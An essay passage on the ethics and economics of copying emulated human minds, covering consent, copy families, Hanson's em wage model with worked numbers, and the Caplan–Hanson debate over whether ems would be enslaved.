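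The argument that the copy should be grateful to exist is no better. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses it using the hypothetical case of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then tests, edits and sells. The company might say that Emma's life is good on balance, and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad reply that benefits don't usually cancel wrongs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, he can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise.

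They also think that consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment harms the person and mainly benefits others. Doctors require much stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from someone who wants a routine operation. Hanne's agreement is closer to the kidney donor's. She also signed without knowing what it is like to wake up as the copy with a deletion date, because nobody knows that yet.

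Releasing the copy from Hanne's agreement seems right, certainly as regards deletion. But the railway has paid for a year of bridge inspections, and the copy has no money and needs expensive hardware to stay alive. The fairest answer may be to treat Hanne's signature as a promise about what another person would do. If the copy refuses, she refunds the fee and pays its running cost, at least until it can earn a living, much as a parent supports a child who turns down the family business. A rule like this would also affect the number of copies, because Hanne could order a hundred only if she could afford the refunds and running costs if some refused. Since the copies all start from one template, if one refuses, most of the others probably will too.

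The railway might offer to save the copy to disk after its year instead of deleting it. Storing a copy is much cheaper than running it, and a saved copy could in principle resume its life later. Bradley and Saad find backups unsatisfactory in Emma's case because they reduce the risk of wrongful destruction but lead to more wrongful creation, and because nothing ensures that someone won't eventually destroy the backups too. Still, for a copy facing deletion on Friday, being saved is clearly the better offer. A court could order the railway to save the copy while the case was being considered.

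### Whether a copy may copy itself

If the copy can refuse Hanne's terms because it has a mind of its own, it can claim authority over that mind on the same grounds that she claimed authority over hers. After a few years it has memories she doesn't share, and nobody knows better than it does what a copy of it would tolerate. It is hard to see why a mind scanned from a brain should have the right to make copies of itself if a mind started from a file doesn't.

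If everyone in the family has this right, the number of copies can grow far beyond what the original person agreed to. Suppose Hanne allows one copy, and each copy makes one more of itself every year. There are 1,024 copies after ten years and over a million after twenty, although Hanne agreed to one and no copy has made more than twenty. She could make her consent conditional on there being no further copies, but a copy could wake up and reject that term too.

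In *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, Koene (2006) asked whether it would be acceptable to revive a person many times and let all the copies live at once. He left open whether the question has an objective or socially responsible answer, or is a matter of personal choice. People who think it's a personal choice can appeal to procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether to have children without the state's permission. Part of the case for that liberty is that interfering with reproduction usually means interfering with someone's body. That part doesn't apply to duplication, which uses a data centre.

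Another part carries over in some cases. Bradley and Saad note that having and raising children is an important part of a worthwhile human life. Somebody might want a copy for similar reasons, as company or so that something of herself goes on. But Emma's makers are a company, which has no life for her to enrich, and they create her to be useful, with no plan to love her or to make her happy for her own sake. If Hanne ordered forty copies for the wages, her decision would look more like the company's than like a couple's decision to have a baby. So would a contract lawyer's decision to multiply because the work pays, an example from the economist Robin Hanson. A company also couldn't acquire the liberty by getting the signature of the person it copies.

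Pregnancy and the work of upbringing limit how many children people have, even without laws, and most parents love the children they have. Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of reproduction would need adapting for digital minds, much as campaign finance laws may limit how billionaires use their freedom of speech. They worry in particular that states and profit-seeking firms would create minds without having a parent's sympathy for them. One modest adaptation would be to require anyone who starts a copy to support it, even if that person is a copy too. People who want a few copies and can look after them would still be free to make them.

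Procreative liberty seems to protect a refusal to reproduce better than a demand to do so, as in the Tennessee embryo case, and every copy could refuse to be copied on the same grounds as Hanne. A copy who wanted another Hanne could therefore make one only from their own current state.

### Who speaks for a family that disagrees

Ten copies of Hanne won't agree about everything for long. They don't need to agree on most matters, such as where each of them lives. But they share a template, a professional reputation and perhaps the old debt to the bank. If one copy licenses the template to a builder of cheap flats, the others may have to compete with a thousand newcomers who have the same training.

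The original is an obvious candidate to decide. If the copies are other people, she brought them into the world and has something like a parent's claim while they are new. Ulrich is sceptical of any ranking. He argues that preferring one copy over another requires some condition besides the information in the brain, such as an unbroken path through space. He asks which copy is married to the original's wife, and allows that it might be the one with the original body, or all of them. But he doesn't dismiss the feeling that the body matters. In his story, a man is delighted to have a robotic twin until the twin is having adventures in space while the man grows old at home. If only the information counted, he should not mind which of them he is.

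When voters can duplicate themselves, a minority can win a vote by making more copies. For example, if three copies want to sell the template and seven don't, the three can win by starting five more. The group could prevent this by giving each branch one vote, much as some inheritance rules have grandchildren divide their dead parent's share. A copy that made four more of itself would then have to split one vote with them. Members of a large branch might reasonably complain that each of them has less say than a copy that never duplicated itself.

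A company could hold the shared property instead. Arbel (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems, in which humans own a corporation and AIs run it. The corporation would hold the computing power its AIs need, so those in control would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Over time it should become a body with consistent aims that people can sue and courts can fine. A bank could easily deal with a family of Hannes organised this way, but the family would stay united by excluding dissenters, probably starting with the copy that refused the railway job.

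None of these arrangements should be used to decide whether a particular member keeps running. If a copy is a separate person, its nine siblings have no more right to vote to delete it than nine brothers have to vote to kill a tenth. Only a copy that had already agreed to give up its life for the family's aims, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms do, would disagree.

### Why informed consent is not enough

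Instead of arguing with the copy that refused, the railway could stop the program, reload the template and try a different Monday, with a friendlier greeting and no mention of deletion before lunch. After enough attempts it might find a Monday on which Hanne says yes, and then give every later copy the same one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would allow people to find a mind's psychological weaknesses by experiment and then use them against all the copies. Emma's makers do something similar. They find that she does bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a nice vacation, so they start her in that belief.

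Bostrom and Shulman think that nobody should put a mind to work without its informed consent, if it is capable of giving it. But they hold that consent can't reliably protect digital minds, even ones as intelligent as a human adult, and they mention two ways it can fail.

One problem with relying on a copy's consent is that somebody may have engineered it. An operator who can edit a template can make a copy that likes bridge inspections, doesn't mind deletion, and sincerely says so when asked. Bradley and Saad describe a start-up problem: nobody can get Emma's consent to the process that makes her willing to consent. They add that she probably can't give informed consent anyway, because her makers have to deceive her thoroughly to test her.

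A faithful copy of Hanne starts from a better position than a mind built from parts. Her values formed over an ordinary life before anyone had a reason to tamper with them, and she could read about the procedure before agreeing to it. This advantage lasts until the operator first edits the copy or carefully chooses which Monday to use.

The other failure can happen without any tampering. Suppose a company scans ten thousand engineers, and all but one insist on having evenings off. The exception, Pål, agrees to work sixteen hours a day for only the cost of running him. He may love the work, or he may never have been able to say no to a boss. Customers who want cheap engineering hire Pål, and soon there are ten million copies of him. Each copy consents, but a temperament that was rare among engineers is now normal among engineers for hire, and Hanne's copies have to accept his terms or go without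 work. Bostrom and Shulman describe the result as an enormous exploited underclass, made from one unusually compliant person because there is market demand for compliance.

People might deliberately choose to copy someone like Pål. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), points out that humans would at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. He expects that, without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide those choices, which could include enslaving the copies.

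Informed consent was designed for people who each make one decision about one life. If someone misjudges what they can bear, or agrees because they were lonely that week, one person suffers and can warn their friends. If that person is copied ten million times, every copy inherits the mistake. Asking each copy again doesn't help much, because on its first morning a copy will give the same answer as the original, who was chosen for agreeing.

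### Being glad to have been made

Bostrom and Shulman therefore add a test that doesn't depend on signed consent. Minds that can evaluate their own creation should be designed and treated so that they are likely to approve of having been created. The test covers both how a copy starts and how the operator treats it afterward, so a good start followed by a miserable year would fail. Because the test is about likely approval, someone has to apply it in advance. Hanne is well placed to predict whether a faithful copy of her would approve, provided she isn't the one receiving the fee.

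A copy can approve of being created without accepting the terms that came with it. The copy that refused the railway job may be glad to exist, which is why it doesn't want the railway to delete it. If its approval were the only test, the railway might have been right to start it, so the test has to be used together with consent.

Approval can also be too easy to get. Plenty of people with hard lives are glad to have been born, and Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected uploads to go further. If they can copy themselves cheaply, evolution favours those who value life even when it is hard or short, and soon most of them do, without anyone engineering the attitude. Bostrom and Shulman make an exception: if a mind would probably be miserable, people should try not to create it, even if it would be glad to exist. Their main worry is engineered consent to misery, but the exception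 would apply equally to minds that accept misery because of selection.

A mind that is both approving and happy passes the test, and the exception doesn't apply to it. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an example from a paper by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. It is a conscious scientific instrument built to want to dive into the sun, and it takes immense pleasure in doing so. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that if the mission is trivial, a mind that would die for it lacks self-respect, and its makers wronged it by making it that way. Another objection is that the probe never had a chance to reflect on its values and change them. Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing a mind to have specific motives is generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. A copy of Hanne that someone had edited to love bridge records would fall between the two positions, because the editing replaced values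 she already had, while the builders of Sun Probe didn't need to replace any.

For changes like that one, Bostrom and Shulman list a further safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a mind review the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it. Suppose the railway wants to reduce the copy's boredom. It saves the copy on Monday, makes the change, and lets the altered copy work for a month. Then it starts the Monday version, shows it the month's records and lets the two talk. The altered copy is a poor judge of the change, because people whose motives have changed may no longer want them changed back. The Monday version of Hanne still has the old motives and can see how the change affected them.

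This gives back some of the authority Hanne lost when the copy refused to do what Hanne had signed for. A saved state is the closest thing a copy has to the original, and it could forbid an alteration without being able to order anyone to work. But every consultation creates another copy of Hanne, who has to be kept running, put back on the disk or deleted once she has given her opinion. A veto is also hard on the altered copy, who may like the way she is now and would lose a month of her life if the railway went back to the Monday file.

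The safeguard also depends on who chooses the saved state. A railway that has kept fifty saved states can wake them one after another until it finds a Hanne who approves, and report only her answer. To prevent this, the copy would have to name the state that will judge her before anyone makes the change, and somebody other than the railway would have to hold the file.

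## How many copies would a market make?

The railway wanted one copy of Hanne for one year. If every engineering firm could hire as many copies of her as it liked, and each copy were free to refuse the work, the number of copies would depend on what the firms would pay. Hanson worked out in 1994 how such a market would grow and where it would stop, and people have disputed his analysis ever since.

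### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who already runs as software. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her job, spouse and belongings, so the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. He treats this as a question of whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

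The offer to pay doesn't matter much if contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, because the copy can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the lender from its fees and still have enough left to be glad it exists. The lender could be the original lawyer, or an investor who takes a share of the risk. A lawyer with no savings can therefore make copies too, provided that lenders expect the wage to stay high enough for long enough to repay them.

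Hanson then considers how the lawyer might feel about being copied. She might enjoy having her copies around and dislike competing with them. These feelings raise or lower the income at which she would agree to be copied, but there is still some income she would accept.

Some lawyers, perhaps most, would reject this reasoning and refuse to copy themselves. Hanson argues that a few willing ones are enough to drive wages down. They keep making copies as long as the wage is above their minimum, and each copy lowers the wage a little. In an ordinary labour market, a lawyer who would work for half the usual fee hardly affects anyone because she can fill only one job, but if she can copy herself, she can fill them all. Wages fall to near the lowest that any willing lawyer will accept, unless there are so few willing lawyers that they can agree to keep fees up. By then there are more contract lawyers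 than before, but many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one woman.

None of this requires the copies to be better lawyers than biological people. When the bioethicist James Hughes summarised the argument as though it did, Hanson replied that his main point was that uploads would cost much less (Hanson and Hughes, 2007, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*). Biological workers aren't safe in a trade that no upload has practised, either. If the wage is high enough to repay the cost of learning the trade, someone will lend a copy the money to learn it.

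### Where the copying stops

Copying has to stop when the wage reaches the running cost, because below that a copy can't pay for its own hardware. It stops earlier if even the least demanding copy wants something more, such as evenings off or a nicer virtual flat. With c again standing for the yearly running cost, let m be the lowest yearly income that any willing copy accepts, and w(N) the yearly wage when N copies are at work. The market then settles at the N for which

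w(N) = max(c, m)

To see what this means for the number, take an invented wage curve for engineers:

w(N) = $100,000 × √(1,000/N)

A thousand copies would earn $100,000 a year each, and the wage would halve each time the number of copies quadrupled. If running a copy costs $1,000 a year and some copies will work for just that amount, copying would stop at 10 million copies, when the wage has fallen to $1,000.

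If the only copies on offer are copies of Hanne, who insist on $1,600, the number stops at about 3.9 million. If a company then scans Pål, the engineer who agrees to everything, and he accepts $1,100, the number rises to about 8.3 million, all of them copies of Pål.

The running cost also matters. Under free copying, halving it to $500 quadruples the number of copies to 40 million and doubles total spending on running them from $10 billion to $20 billion a year. The size of these effects depends on the square root in the curve. If the wage fell faster as copies joined the market, cheaper hardware would add fewer of them. Nobody has measured such a curve, because no copied workers exist.

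### What *The Age of Em* changed

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) expands the essay into a description of a whole society. It keeps the wage argument and its two conditions. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems will copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Skilled workers lose their wage premium in this market, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Hanson therefore expects an em economy to employ more lawyers, relative to janitors, than ours does.

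In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers can make a thousand useful small adjustments to the scanned minds. Even if he is right about wages, the number of copies could still be uncertain by a factor of sixteen, since in the example a wage of $4,000 gives 625,000 copies and a wage of $1,000 gives 10 million.

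Part of the gap between wage and running cost pays for training. In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an io9 interview he gave while writing the book, Hanson splits the wage into the hardware cost, the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. If training costs $50 million, it adds $5 to the wage when ten million copies share the cost, but $50,000 when only a thousand do. Small specialised trades would therefore have few copies and keep fairly high wages, even if copying were free.

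Hanson also came to expect that most working copies would be short-lived. An em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware time as a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. In the book, Hanson calls these copies "spurs" and estimates that they cut hardware time by a factor of two or three, though whatever a spur learns is lost. With a threefold saving, a year of eight-hour shifts costs $333 instead of $1,000, and firms in the example would buy 90 million shifts a day. Only 30 million copies would be running at any moment, but if each shift used a new copy, firms would start about 33 billion copies a year.

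Speed makes the count even less meaningful. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so hardware for ten million copies at human speed could run ten thousand at a thousand times human speed, the speed Hanson expects to be typical. The firms would get about the same amount of thinking from a thousandth as many people. The book's *Introduction* puts the total at many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, most of them copies of about a thousand humans.

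### When a family sets its own number

If copies end up earning only their running cost, a copy family has good reason to limit how many it makes. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected some families to set the number centrally, so that no member was free to make more. He compared them to software companies, which charge much more for a program than an extra copy costs to make because they have to recover the cost of writing it.

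In the example, a family with the only good engineer would stop well short of 10 million copies. Its total earnings, N × w(N), grow only with the square root of N. An extra copy earns the going wage but lowers what all the others earn, and on this curve that loss is half the new copy's wage. Profit peaks when the remaining half just covers the running cost. The family therefore charges $2,000, stops at 2.5 million copies and makes a profit of $2.5 billion a year.

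Rivals quickly erode this. Suppose that several families have equally good engineers, and that each family picks its most profitable number given how many the others run. (Economists call this Cournot competition.)

| Competing families | Yearly wage | Total copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2 | $1,333 | 5.6 million |
| 10 | $1,053 | 9.0 million |
| No limit | $1,000 | 10 million |

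If the families compete on price instead, two are enough to bring the price down to $1,000, because each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less.

A company that owned the only working method of scanning would be in the same position as the single family for a while. In a mailing-list post, *Re: No AI for Nano*, Hanson (2000) agreed that wages would fall to the cost of hardware and energy "once there is enough competitive entry", but he expected them to stay higher until competitors found substitutes for the first company's intellectual property.

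It is less clear that a family could control its own members. In a comment thread on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks a family would pay for a copy's training and marketing in return for a fraction of its wages. The copy could start another copy to fill a new job, but only if the new copy paid the fraction too, so no member could agree to work for just the cost of running it. Families without such contracts would never recover what they spent on training, and would go bankrupt.

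A critic in the thread replied that someone has to enforce the contracts. A copy that must choose between deletion and a wage the contract forbids has nothing to lose by breaking the contract, and a single defector can copy itself until the family's margin is gone. The family could prevent this by owning its members outright, but it would then have to secure the data of clever minds that are trying to escape.

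Hanson's contracts probably explain why wages would stay high enough to pay for training, because a defector who undercuts the family removes the incentive to train the next engineer. They don't show that a family could hold the wage at double the running cost for long. The family would need to control the template, the machines and the customers at once, and rival families could still undercut it.

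### What each copy costs the others

In the 1994 essay, Hanson argued that falling wages wouldn't be bad from the point of view of people with many copies. By choosing to copy themselves, they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one, as parents choose children over a life of leisure. Hal Finney, a programmer who had commented on a draft of the essay, wasn't convinced. In Finney (2000), *Re: Upload Economics*, he pointed out that each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, but still make one or two copies of itself, perhaps because someone paid it to. Together, the uploads would end up with the many poorer copies that none of them wanted.

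In the engineers example, at 2.5 million copies, one more earns $2,000 a year and costs $1,000 to run, so whoever makes it gains $1,000. But it also lowers every other copy's annual wage by about 0.04 cents, which adds up to $1,000 across the family. Each copy after that reduces the family's total profit, though it is still profitable for whoever makes it. The family's annual profit falls from $2.5 billion at 2.5 million copies to zero at 10 million.

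Hanson (2000) replied that the effect is a pecuniary externality, a harm that one seller does to others only by changing the price. Anyone who makes a better product harms competitors in this way, and in a competitive market there is no net loss because customers gain what the sellers lose. He added that, with some redistribution, allowing uploads would leave every creature, upload or not, better off.

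His point about the total holds in the example. If the wage equals what the last copy's work is worth to its customer, customers gain $5 billion a year as the number of copies rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. They could repay the family the $2.5 billion it loses and keep the rest. But Finney also asked whether everyone else's riches came from value transferred away from the copied uploads, and in this example they do. The essay predicts that most other people will gain partly by owning shares in firms that lend to uploads.

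Repaying the copies is also difficult, because paying each one leads the market to make more. If the customers give every copy $500 a year, a copy can live on a wage of $500, so the market makes more until there are 40 million, each with the same $1,000 as before. A payment to the whole family would avoid this if it didn't grow with the number of members, but the family would also have to stop its members from copying themselves to get a larger share. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson said that keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would require preventing the vast majority of them from existing.

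Whether ten million copies with nothing to spare are worse than a thousand rich ones depends partly on what their lives are like. *The Age of Em* describes ems who work for at least half of their waking hours, but in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger or physical illness. Hanson also points out that living near subsistence has been normal for almost all animals and for most of human history. Caplan, at Econlib (2016), doubts that this would comfort a parent whose child was about to earn a near-subsistence wage.

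### What could stop it earlier

The $1,000 running cost would require hardware far cheaper than today's. A human emulation would need at least 4,500 top-end chips, by the crude estimate given earlier. If each chip draws a kilowatt and electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $2 million a year per copy. At that cost, the market would make two copies under the engineers' wage curve. Ten million copies on these chips would need more than ten times the electricity the world now generates.

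Even with much better chips, power and cooling remain a large expense. In Hanson's em cities, pipes for cooling and transport take up about half the volume, and ems spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. If the $1,000 running cost is split the same way, halving the price of chips lowers it only to $750, which gives about 18 million copies instead of 40 million.

A shortage of hardware would limit the number of copies without making them richer. Suppose there are only enough machines to run a million engineers. Each could earn about $3,160, but other copies waiting to run will offer nearly all of that for a machine. The critic at Overcoming Bias describes this as a continuous auction of computing time, in which some copy is always willing to bid everything it earns. The surplus goes to the owners of the machines, which gives them a strong reason to build more.

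Employers also need time to absorb new workers. Hanson noted in 1994 that jobs differ, and that people learn most of a job by working with colleagues. At first those colleagues would mostly be biological people working at ordinary speed, which would limit how quickly even a very fast copy could learn the job. Going from a thousand copies to 10 million takes over thirteen doublings. If firms can double the number of copies they employ once a year, wages stay above running cost for more than a decade. *The Age of Em* has the whole economy doubling roughly every month, and at that pace the same growth in copies would take little more than a year.

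In some trades, extra copies of the same person are of limited use. Ten copies of Hanne checking a bridge design are likely to miss the same fault, so a firm would pay more for an engineer with a different mind than for an eleventh Hanne. Hanson expected large families of copies to be at a disadvantage wherever creativity matters. Copies would be more useful in contract law, because clients could rely on a standard lawyer whose reputation they already know. For creative work, the market might copy many people but make fewer copies of each, and the total could still be large.

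People may not want so many copies. In *Re: No AI for Nano* (2000), a contributor to the mailing list asked Hanson why he wanted lots of them. The contributor argued that for most people the drive to reproduce is more a desire for sex than for reproduction in the abstract, and that life as a copy on subsistence wages sounded miserable. Hanson had already accepted that people's current values would limit the number of copies, since few productive people today would work for subsistence. But he expected those values to change, because copying would favour the few who would. That selection doesn't have to go far for his wage argument, which needs only a few people in each trade who are willing from the start.

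### Cheaper work from other software

All these numbers rest on the assumption that copying a person is the cheapest way to get the work done. Hanson stated this assumption in his 1994 essay, which considers what would happen if brains could run as software before anyone knew how to design human-level AI. He expected the era of uploads to end once such AI was available on comparably cheap hardware. In the io9 interview, he estimated from talking to experienced AI researchers that their fields had covered five to ten percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away. *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway there when ems arrive.

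As of late 2026, this order of events looks unlikely. Commercial AI systems already draft contracts, write software and do office work that would take a person hours, while the most complete running brain model is of a fly that can't learn. The Allen Institute estimated that a human emulation would take a few decades. For Hanson's market to appear, AI progress would have to stall before it replaced skilled workers and not resume until scanning caught up. That could happen, since firms still employ engineers and lawyers and people still have to catch AI systems' mistakes, but it is a lot to assume. Hanson hasn't abandoned the scenario, and gave a talk on it at a 2026 event, *The Age of EM*. His example of a contract lawyer now looks dated, though, since AI systems can draft contracts. In a footnote to the essay, he suggested that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough to run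 an AI contract lawyer, slowly, if anyone knew how to write the software.

Competition from AI caps the wage. If an AI system can do an engineer's yearly work for $1,500, the family that charged $2,000 has to match that price, and its best number of copies rises from 2.5 million to about 4.4 million. Free copying isn't affected, because copies at $1,000 are still cheaper than the AI. If the AI's price falls to $900, firms stop hiring copies, and the number the labour market supports drops from 10 million to zero. In practice the change would be more gradual, because AI takes over some tasks before others. For a time, AI could even raise the wage for tasks that only copies could do.

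Copies and AI systems also compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how biological workers' wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. If AI can replace labour everywhere, and production also needs something scarce that investment can't quickly expand, each extra worker adds less than the last. A copy has to rent chips to stay alive. If an AI system earns more per chip than a copy does, its owner can outbid the copy, and the copy's running cost rises even as its wage falls.

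AI might also make emulation possible sooner, since it has already made tracing neurons much cheaper. But an AI that could solve the rest of the problem, including how each part of a brain works, could probably also design bridges. So the sooner AI makes emulation possible, the less likely it is that anyone will need to hire an emulated worker like Hanne.

People could still pay for copies with money from elsewhere. Some customers may insist on a human mind for a judge, a therapist or a friend. Others may want to go on living after their bodies fail, or to have a twin. In Hanson's terms, a copy with no wage has to live on the interest from its initial endowment. At a running cost of $1,000 a year and an annual return of three percent, that takes about $33,000 per copy. A person who left a million dollars could therefore support thirty copies of herself.

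## Can copying be left to a single owner?

A woman who leaves money for thirty twins and a firm that wants a million engineers might use the same template. The number of copies an owner wants depends on what the copies are for, so leaving copying to the owner also leaves the purpose to the owner. (An owner here is whoever can in practice start, stop and duplicate the template, whatever a court would say about title.)

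| Purpose | Copies wanted | What ends the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | One idle template, none running | The owner has a safe spare |
| Labour | As many as pay their way | The price of their work falls too far |
| Experiment | Possibly thousands, for a short time | The experimenter has an answer |
| Political power | Enough for a majority | Victory, unless rivals also make copies |

Suppose the railway wants to test ten changes to a copy's working day, such as a longer lunch break or a false date on the calendar, in every combination. That takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, copies, all started from one file so that any difference in their work comes from the changes. Hanson, who didn't advocate the practice, thought in 1994 that if reruns of this kind, combined with the equivalent of drugs or torture, were an effective way to change uploads' values, someone somewhere would probably use them.

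An owner seeking political power could use far more copies. If four million people vote in a country that lets copies vote, and 40 percent of them support the owner's party, 800,001 loyal copies would give it a majority. A rival party with its own template could do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop until the hardware ran out. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy has to regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote.

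A purpose that needs few copies, or only one, can still be harmful. A reader at Econlib imagined a religious group that gets hold of a copy of somebody it considers a sinner and runs it in endless torment.

### The case for one owner

If every running Hanne has to come from one company's servers, it is clear whom to sue when something goes wrong. The company also has a strong reason to guard the template, which is worth much less once other people have it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, to keep investors paying for training, the law might have to restrict digital minds from selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, which for a copy of Hanne is more or less herself.

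A sole owner also makes fewer copies than a competitive market would, because this keeps the price up. In the earlier example with engineers, the owner makes 2.5 million copies instead of 10 million.

But this restraint weakens when the owner can ignore what the copies want. Suppose the only copies on offer belong to a family of free Hannes, who each insist on $1,600 a year. On the same wage curve, the family would do best with about 980,000 copies. An owner who can ignore that demand pays only $1,000 per copy for hardware and power, and does best with 2.5 million copies. If the owner saves another $200 per copy by dropping the nicer virtual flats and the evenings off, the most profitable number rises to 3.9 million.

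### What the owner doesn't pay for

The owner pays for chips and electricity, but the copies bear the misery, fear and lost years. Making workers miserable costs an ordinary employer some money, because they leave or ask for higher pay. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, a short review of the economics of slavery, calls ease of changing jobs the main difference between ordinary employment and one common form of slavery.

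A copy can't change jobs if the owner controls the machine it runs on. Even an escape or a strike by one copy wouldn't hurt the owner much, because the owner could load the template again and replace the worker the same day. Slaveholders at least had money invested in each person, though Hanson notes that many still worked slaves to death for quick returns. The owner of a template has almost nothing invested in a copy beyond what it has learned since it started.

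A reader who commented on Hanson's review hoped that competition would make it unprofitable to enslave copies. Slavery pays only if the work earns more than it costs to keep and control the worker. If competition has pushed wages to within 0.1 percent of the running cost, an owner would spend more on watching and punishing a copy than the copy could earn them. This is a good argument about a crowded market, but a sole owner has kept prices up. In the example, each copy earns $2,000 and costs $1,000 to run, which leaves $1,000 per copy to spend on guards.

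### Would owners want slaves?

In 2016 Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan argued on their blogs about whether ems would be slaves. In his first review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan complained that Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how people usually behave, even though he expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint.

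Hanson later said Caplan believed that all ems would be fully slaves with no human personality. Caplan replied that this overstated his view, and that he thinks a large majority would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". The misunderstanding wasn't entirely Hanson's fault, since he quotes Caplan in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* as writing that ems own nothing and humans hold all the wealth.

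Caplan's argument starts from his expectation that most people, and so most legal systems, will not see ems as human. In another post, Caplan (2016) predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat animals, roughly as they treat characters in a video game. His evidence is that attitudes in *Twilight Zone* episodes change at once when a character turns out to be a machine. A reader objected that television is very weak evidence, and recalled a story in which somebody feels terrible about hurting a robot that shrieks.

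If neither morality nor law protects the copies, Caplan thinks an owner's only selfish reason not to treat them as slaves is not knowing how much a worker can do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine workers in ten. With copies, the owner could find out what a worker can do by running a few dozen under threat of death, then punish any later copy that did less. Owners would still prefer docile workers, because terrorising people costs money. Caplan also expects that kindness will become more expensive as the number of copies grows, and that docile copies won't rebel.

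In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that slaves under Stalin and the Nazis weren't known for their productivity. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan (2016) answered that research on motivation is based on workers who can quit, and that the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. This is a single striking example, and Stalin also rewarded the leading scientists with money, cars and country houses, so it's hard to say how much of the work was due to fear.

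The two also disagreed about docility. Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, and noted that in personality research it correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He had a point about creative work, but his own review reports that buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, which suggests they cared about at least one kind of obedience.

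Hanson also argued from history that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is too low. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states, roughly a third.

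Hanson recognised that the exact percentage matters less for copies. If slavery is legal and one productive em is enslaved, copies of that em could fill every job in which slavery is profitable. He thinks there would be few such jobs, because most em work would be complex and an owner could get better results by lending a copy money and letting it choose how to repay the debt.

Peter McCluskey, a reader at Econlib, doubted that human owners could watch copies closely enough. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through 2.7 years between daily inspections. The owner would have to rely on em managers, who might sympathise with their workers. The owner could copy one loyal, unsympathetic manager, but that manager could also change during the years between inspections.

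Hanson's other defence, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be murder victims. He imagines successful professionals who volunteer in a world where slavery is illegal. But the volunteers' expectations wouldn't bind the owner once they were dead, and the ban on slavery that he relies on is itself a limit on the owner. Hanson's reply may show that Caplan is too gloomy about ems in general, but it doesn't show that an owner would treat them well without such a ban.

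Caplan doesn't see any of this as a reason to prevent the outcome. He doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so he thinks they would suffer no more than paper in a shredder, and humans would be fabulously rich. If he is wrong about consciousness but right about how owners would behave, the outcome would be a catastrophe.

Hanson warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property, like software or dogs, might be "especially unwise" because they could rebel. He observed that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because they are friends and partly because nobody knows which group would be next, whereas slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled. He wanted uploads to live, trade and borrow alongside everybody else. If Caplan is right that owners would choose docile people to copy, the copies would not pose this threat, and anyone who wanted to free them would have to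 argue that freedom would be good for the copies.

### "Lena": a volunteer who loses control

In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), Miguel Acevedo volunteers for a brain scan with high hopes, much as Hanson's professionals would. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the scan, the first of a human brain that could run without quickly crashing. Its title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén, cropped from *Playboy*, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. The story is not a forecast, and qntm later published a post titled "'Lena' Isn't about Uploading". In *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective*, Mercator (2023) describes the story's original theme as dehumanisation and automation. Still, qntm works out the practical details more fully than most writers on ownership do.

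In the story, Acevedo, a neurology graduate, consents to research and survives a scan at a university laboratory in New Mexico in 2031. When a copy of him wakes up, it is excited and guesses which of two planned experiments it will take part in. Nothing suggests that he set an end date for the research or that a copy could refuse. He could most easily have arranged both before the scan, when the laboratory still needed his cooperation.

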